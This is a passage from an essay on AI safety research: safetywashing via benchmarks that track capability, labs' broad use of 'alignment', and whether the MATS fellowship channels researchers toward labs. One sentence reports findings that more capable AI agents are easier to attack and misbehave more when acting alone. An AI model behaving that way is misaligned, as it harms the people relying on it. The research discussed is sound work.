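Another commenter objected that correlation doesn't measure how much a score rises. If the truthfulness scores in the invented example ran from 30.0 to 30.4 in the same order, the correlation would still be 90%, but no lab could advertise such a small gain. Safetywashing depends on the slope, the amount by which the safety score rises as capability does. A researcher on the project largely accepted this. If scores barely vary between models, a real safety improvement would stand out, so the benchmark would be harder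 to abuse.

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as the paper says. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation can also mean that a benchmark fails to capture the property people care about. The correlations also change as models improve. The researchers say that TruthfulQA seemed to track capability less closely among weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to expect the same pattern for sycophancy.

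The most important limit is that a high correlation doesn't show that outside safety research improves capabilities. In the invented example, more capable models are more truthful, but nothing suggests that making model A more truthful would improve its maths. The capabilities externality objection depends on that kind of effect. A high correlation does suggest that the problem may shrink as models grow, which would make work on it redundant rather than harmful. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* draws this conclusion and advises safety researchers to leave such problems to capabilities researchers. Its title refers to Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat cleverer methods that don't.

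A high correlation can even be a sign of past success. The researchers' ideal is a training method that makes every safety property improve with capability, and they expected RLHF to do some of this for truthfulness. If outsiders invented such a method and every lab adopted it, the benchmark would look like a measure of capability because the research had worked.

Ren and colleagues make a stronger charge against scalable oversight, saying that many of its methods are general capability improvements under another name. Their evidence is that scores on QuALITY and GPQA, two question sets common in this research, correlate with general capability across models. But a researcher studying oversight can keep the model fixed and measure how much a method helps a person find the right answer, and the correlation across models doesn't bear on that. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers gradually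 abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on how well image models handle corrupted pictures, for instance, early measures controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. That is a good reason to distrust a lab's headline scores, but it is not evidence that the underlying research was useless.

### Evidence from 2026

All these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was already well ahead of those models when the researchers added it in an appendix. Later work uses different benchmarks, mostly for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), so it doesn't directly update the figures for question sets like TruthfulQA. It does suggest that the correlation between capability and safety depends heavily on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −45% between capability and misalignment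 scores across 21 models. Adding 19 more brought it to −16%, and among the 19 alone it was 7%. Models of similar capability from different organisations had different safety scores, and within organisations the correlations averaged near zero. Developers' choices seem to affect these scores in ways that capability does not predict.

Other evidence suggests that some safety problems grow with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack, or that they misbehave more when acting alone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 just because it could help someone design a weapon. A lab can't easily use benchmarks like these to present a more capable model as a safer one. *Frontier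 Lag* (2026) names the 2024 paper as the closest precedent for an audit of how academics misreport what AI can do.

### How labs came to use the word "alignment"

Labs can also blur the distinction through their use of the word "alignment". In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that they stretched it to cover building the product. WebGPT is one of his examples, but the clearest is Anthropic's first paper, "A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment", which set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo says that Anthropic invented the assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and that it described this as tackling alignment directly.

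In Ngo's account, "helpful" merged alignment with capabilities, while "harmless" came to include avoiding political offence and protecting the company's brand. He also describes how the word "alignment" spread from research on the hard parts of the problem to Christiano's work on RLHF and then to Amodei's larger models, each justified by its connection to the one before. People came to treat each as a central example of alignment, though each was further from the original problem.

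One of the researchers behind the 2024 paper commented on Ngo's essay that they had measured what he described. The results support his point about "helpful", because scores on benchmarks of user preferences largely track capability. The results can't show whether anyone was insincere, and Ngo says he doesn't know which of the Anthropic paper's researchers were. An innocent explanation is also possible, since researchers who want to study how an AI assistant goes wrong need an assistant to study, and much later alignment research has used one.

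Marks, the Anthropic researcher who defended RLHF as a first step, replied that alignment versus capabilities "isn't really a distinction that carves reality at its joints". He said anyone who studies one will keep running into questions about the other. He thinks researchers who avoid capabilities questions do worse science, and that those who pursue them in secret also hold science back. Like Christiano, he expects almost any progress on alignment to make AI easier to sell.

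Ngo answered that he wants research that tries to explain surprising behaviour rather than only testing whether a technique works. He doesn't want to restrict what people study or define alignment more tightly, and he is happy with some work that is quite relevant to capabilities, such as research on double descent, where performance gets worse and then better again as a model grows. He and Marks agree that the line between alignment and capabilities research is blurry. Marks concludes that researchers shouldn't police that line, while Ngo concludes that nobody should trust a project just because it is labelled alignment.

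Marks gives good reasons not to forbid research questions, but those reasons don't justify reporting a capability gain as a safety gain. A lab can study whatever it likes and still report how much of an improvement came from using a bigger model.

Marks also restated Ngo's worry that even if Marks's research is good for the world, it lends credibility to the "AI safety" label, which companies can then use to recruit people for capabilities work. Marks thought this made a lot of sense, but he prefers to keep out of public disputes over which groups deserve support. An outside researcher's endorsement is probably worth more to a lab than an employee's, because it looks independent. Outsiders are also freer to object when a lab misuses their results, and they may need to do so publicly. The BBQ paper explained what its easier questions were for, but a lab still cited them as evidence of safety.

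## Do training programmes steer researchers towards the labs and narrow what they study?

Many people now enter alignment research through mentored training programmes. The largest is MATS, originally called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. In its first four years it trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and others from non-profits and government institutes. Each fellow works with a mentor on a research project for about three months, while MATS pays a stipend and covers housing and computing costs. Many fellows then stay for another six months.

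Mentors largely decide who gets in and what they work on. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and language models screened and scored them. Roughly 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked their own applicants, and about 120 received offers. MATS influences research topics mainly by choosing the mentors.

Critics say that MATS sends people into capabilities work, that it supplies labs with safety staff who work on the labs' priorities, and that its choice of mentors makes research agendas more alike. These charges are separate, since a programme could send nobody into capabilities work and still train people who all study the same thing.

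### Where alumni go

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned), 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4% worked on capabilities.

That 1.4% is one person. Two more alumni of those programmes chose the capabilities category too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them would make it three out of 74, or 4%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage where a model learns from a huge body of text, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve safety. More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and those with capabilities jobs may have been less keen to.

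Later figures are less well defined. In the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, estimated that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at leading labs and 22% on safety at for-profit companies. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In 2026 someone from MATS gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in capabilities. If 80% work in safety, that ratio implies 10% work in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate. The ratio came without a definition, so it may include jobs that people have since left or capabilities jobs outside the leading labs, which Kidd did not count.

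A separate database covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Its compiler estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at leading labs but not explicitly on safety teams. Some of those people may not build capabilities. The compiler classified jobs partly with AI tools and partly by eye, and called the results directional.

None of these figures gives the share of alumni that labs employ. Kidd's estimates suggest it is at most about a quarter, since his for-profit category also includes companies that don't build the most capable models. In a survey of 123 alumni from late 2025, MATS put between 50% and 100% of each cohort's respondents in a "frontier lab" category. But it didn't define the category, most of the people in it were also counted as working at AI safety organisations, and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

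### The break-even sum

Suppose one safety hire does an amount of good *g* and one capabilities hire does an amount of harm *h*. A programme that produces eight safety hires for every capabilities hire does net harm only if *h* is more than eight times *g*.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a safety hire. One critic would class alignment work as capabilities work if it makes current models more reliable but won't carry over to much more powerful ones. The table starts with 100 alumni, 80 of whom work in safety. It uses Kidd's figure of 22% for safety jobs at for-profit companies, which overstates the number at labs.

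| How the 22 safety jobs at companies count | Break-even if 10 others build capabilities | Break-even if 2 others do |
|---|---|---|
| As safety work | 8.0 | 40 |
| As neither good nor harmful | 5.8 | 29 |
| Half as safety, half as capabilities | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| As capabilities work | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In the bottom row, for example, there are 58 safety hires and either 32 or 24 capabilities hires. The difference between the 8 to 1 ratio and Kidd's 2% matters a lot in the top row and very little in the bottom one. Anyone who thinks that safety teams at labs mostly do capabilities work should therefore worry much more about those teams than about the few alumni who openly moved to capabilities work.

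Christiano's numbers from the dispute with Conjecture give a rough value for *h*/*g*. If safety researchers are 1% to 10% of the total, one more person increases safety research by a percentage 10 to 100 times as large as the increase they would bring to AI research in general. He takes ten months of safety progress to offset one month of acceleration, so a capabilities hire does 10% to 100% as much harm as a safety hire does good, and the programme passes in every row. The person who gave the 8 to 1 ratio was more optimistic, guessing that a programme would break even with one safety researcher for every hundred in capabilities, though they said one for every ten was not a crazy figure.

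Someone who accepts Soares's argument about serial time would put the harm of acceleration much higher. If safety researchers are 10% of the total and the programme sends eight people into safety work for each one it sends into capabilities work, it does more harm than good when a month of acceleration is more than 80 times as bad as a month of safety progress is good. If all the company safety jobs count as capabilities work, that threshold falls to about 18 times.

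A head count also gives every hire equal weight. If earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk share the blame for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a few careers could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Nor does a head count show what alumni would have done without MATS. Some would have joined capabilities teams or found safety jobs anyway. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruiting from 2018 to 2020. The commenter's most obvious effect on anyone was to persuade a participant to work on AI safety, and that participant took a capabilities job at OpenAI a few months later. This is one case, but such cases are hard to find in a programme's employment statistics. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), an advertisement for someone to improve the data, describes the organisation's read on its own impact as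 "still more qualitative than it should be".

### Safety jobs at labs

It is harder to measure whether lab safety teams serve the labs' priorities than where people work. There is better evidence that fellows want to join those teams. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which organisations should come to a career fair, the top choices were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS reported that mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team, and that 16% could found a research organisation.

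A critic who works in AI policy asked whether training staff for labs was the best use of such a programme, since labs already attract and pay technical people more easily than governments do. MATS replied that most of these fellows worked on topics for which labs had world-leading teams. The critic suspected that the influence ran both ways, with some people choosing those topics because they wanted to work at labs. MATS had also chosen the mentors and the fellows, so it could hardly take their interests as given.

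Mentors also rated how committed fellows in the same cohort were to reducing AI risk. A score of 5 out of 10 meant that a fellow was partly motivated by reducing risk but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. The median was 8, which MATS found encouraging. But 63% of the fellows who scored 5 or less had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or more. Lab mentors may have marked more strictly. Another critic thought it much more likely that their fellows were less committed, and objected to relying on lab mentors' ratings at all, because these mentors had made the career choice that worried the critic.

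There is a case for lab safety teams even if people's motives are mixed. A mentor from Google DeepMind argued that whoever builds AGI needs a world-class alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the best models. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that labs separate safety research from the work of putting it into products. Labs fill the product jobs mostly from their own engineers, so fellows are more likely to get research jobs. This suggests the bottom row of the table is too harsh, although a lab can still use its researchers' findings to improve its products.

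A sceptical commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* asked why scarce charitable money should help extremely rich companies recruit. If the labs would have found equally good people without MATS, the money achieved little. It achieved more if MATS made the safety teams larger, or staffed them with people more willing to object when something was wrong. MATS says it aims for both, but its career data don't show whether it succeeds.

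### Has the research become narrower?

In late 2025 Habryka wrote under Kidd's post that half the people finishing a MATS programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that their eyes glazed over when he talked about AI strategy. Kidd said that, in his experience, this was incorrect. Simon Lermen, who attended in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025, thought it "sadly somewhat true", though he believed most fellows were very concerned about the risk. He had once polled them and found that a significant minority had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book about it. Lermen then started a thread about recruitment, where he proposed testing applicants on basic alignment arguments without internet access.

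These are all anecdotes, but Kidd also offered some numbers in *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would fall if MATS had become a prestigious route to well-paid jobs, and that ratings would rise if more mentors wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed about the ratings. He thought Habryka had noticed a shift from theoretical to empirical research, which Kidd welcomed. So they disagree more about whether the change is desirable than about what has happened.

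One participant in Lermen's thread compared the mentors in the latest programme with those in an early one, which the participant thought was probably that of winter 2022–23. The latest programme listed five mentors under "agency", but by the participant's count two of them studied AI agents, one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, and only two were trying to work out the principles of agency. The early programme had fewer mentors overall, but six worked on something like those principles. This comparison is better evidence than an impression, but it covers only one topic and two cohorts.

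A former critic of MATS estimated that between a third and a half of projects in the winter 2023–24 cohort were on mechanistic interpretability, a fine-grained kind of interpretability. The critic was working from memory, but MATS's own figures for that cohort support the estimate: 44% in interpretability, 18% in evaluations and demonstrations, 17% in oversight and control, and 8% in agent foundations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Hendrycks blaming the wider enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", though the cause is a matter of opinion.

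The MATS scoring formula for summer 2026 may add to the effect. For empirical research, MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It then multiplied the research score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with 80 points in every category would score 80 with a direct match and 64 with a distant one. This favours people who already do the kind of research that mentors offer. A mentor with an unusual topic could still attract a direct match, so the rule disadvantages people changing fields more than it disadvantages unusual topics.

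Some complaints are about depth. One mentor at a MATS poster session thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. Deep work is hard to finish in three months, and a project with a clear result does more for a fellow's career, even when mentors want fellows to spend the time thinking. This mentor had begun choosing people who would be content to sit and think.

### The replies

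Kidd's main defence is that MATS supports a wide range of research. In January 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he compared MATS to a hedge fund or, more likely, an index fund, with a broad portfolio and a few moonshots. He has also said that MATS deliberately makes "diversity picks" when choosing mentors, and that the committee choosing them includes people who disagree with one another.

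Kidd's comparison with an index fund partly weakens his case. An index fund usually buys shares in proportion to each company's size, so it copies whatever concentration the market already has. If the labs have drawn most researchers towards certain topics, a programme that supports topics in proportion to the available mentors will reproduce the labs' influence. The diversity picks should counteract this, but Kidd didn't give their number. When a critic accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems, Kidd answered that the decision had been difficult and that the accusation concerned two people. The critic confirmed this and admitted having given no argument. Kidd also conceded that choosing a committee always introduces some bias.

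Another defender in Lermen's thread argued that execution is now scarcer than ideas, because most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out. The defender added that modern experiments need strong engineers, who can build useful research tools without believing that AI threatens human survival. One reply was that senior researchers have always had spare ideas, and another was that ideas likely to solve alignment are still rare. Both sides can be right, because a good idea for the next experiment needn't be a good plan for aligning a much more capable AI. But a programme that trains people only to carry out experiments relies on someone else to choose the right ones.

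The defender conceded that mentors may care too much about finishing the current project, so MATS might need to look for people who will still be reducing risk years later. Someone else had pointed out that fellows who understand why AI might go badly are less likely to take capabilities jobs at OpenAI. If so, selecting for engineering skill alone would narrow research further and worsen the career figures.

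The critic who had complained about interpretability said that MATS later moved away from it, and had a higher opinion of the programme as a result, but didn't know why it had changed. This is some evidence that MATS can correct an excessive focus on one topic, but it doesn't show that labs neglect the newer topics.

Kidd also wants more people to found organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with founders, and says that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something. New organisations could employ people on neglected agendas. But Habryka expects that young founders will usually end up selling labs vaguely safety-related reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which labs train their models. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations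 that promote it. Habryka replied that the business had only just become highly profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

### How capture could happen without bad faith

Employers' hiring preferences can shape what outsiders study, even if no lab tells them what to work on. In its 23 interviews, MATS found that technical organisations strongly preferred "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments on established agendas. MATS suggested that people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations expected to need more agenda-setters within two years, as AI takes over the routine work, but fellows looking for jobs now have to meet employers' current preferences.

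The interviews also showed that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. When MATS asked alumni what had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellow who wants a job at a lab therefore has good reason to pick a mentor the lab respects and a project the mentor will praise. Even if each fellow chooses sensibly, the field ends up with too many people on the same few topics.

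Publication rules have a similar effect inside labs. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers have less reason to spend months on work that the company may not let them publish. This is one anonymous account of one company. It applies directly to alumni who join that company, and to outsiders only if they work with its staff or follow its published research.

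Charities pay for much of the outside work. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. MATS credits Coefficient Giving and two other charitable funders with keeping it running. The sceptic who asked about charitable money argued that a safety organisation gets its feedback from funders, labs and local prestige rather than from customers, as an ordinary start-up would. The sceptic also said that an organisation that wants to grow quickly needs Coefficient Giving, whose senior staff were until recently recommending jobs at labs as often the best strategy. If so, charitable funding could favour research that labs like, even though the labs aren't paying for it.

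Researchers who hold back from capabilities work also get little reward for it. A commenter on *What just happened?* wrote in 2026 that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Others in the thread call him Jan, and he is almost certainly Jan Kulveit, who leads ACS, a research group in Prague. He says the group held a retreat in early 2023 where members discussed how language models were limited by having no scratchpad to think on, and how software built around a model could make it a better agent. They thought these ideas would obviously advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and studied the theory of agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thinks it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous if it had pursued the other ideas.

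A funder can't easily tell a group that kept quiet about useful ideas from one that never had any. If the ideas were as obvious as Kulveit says, keeping quiet probably delayed them very little. His point about incentives holds either way, because keeping quiet put the group at a disadvantage that a less cautious one would have avoided.

Another commenter replied that anyone who takes extinction seriously should much prefer trouble with funding to speeding up extinction. Kulveit thought that he and perhaps some tens of people he knew could reason like that sensibly. In most other cases, he said, people trade safety for money without knowing it, because their beliefs gradually change until the rewarded choice seems harmless or even helpful. In his view, intelligence only gives them better justifications. This would explain how honest researchers could come to share a lab's priorities. The explanation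 is hard to test, because someone who joined a lab for good reasons would sound much the same.
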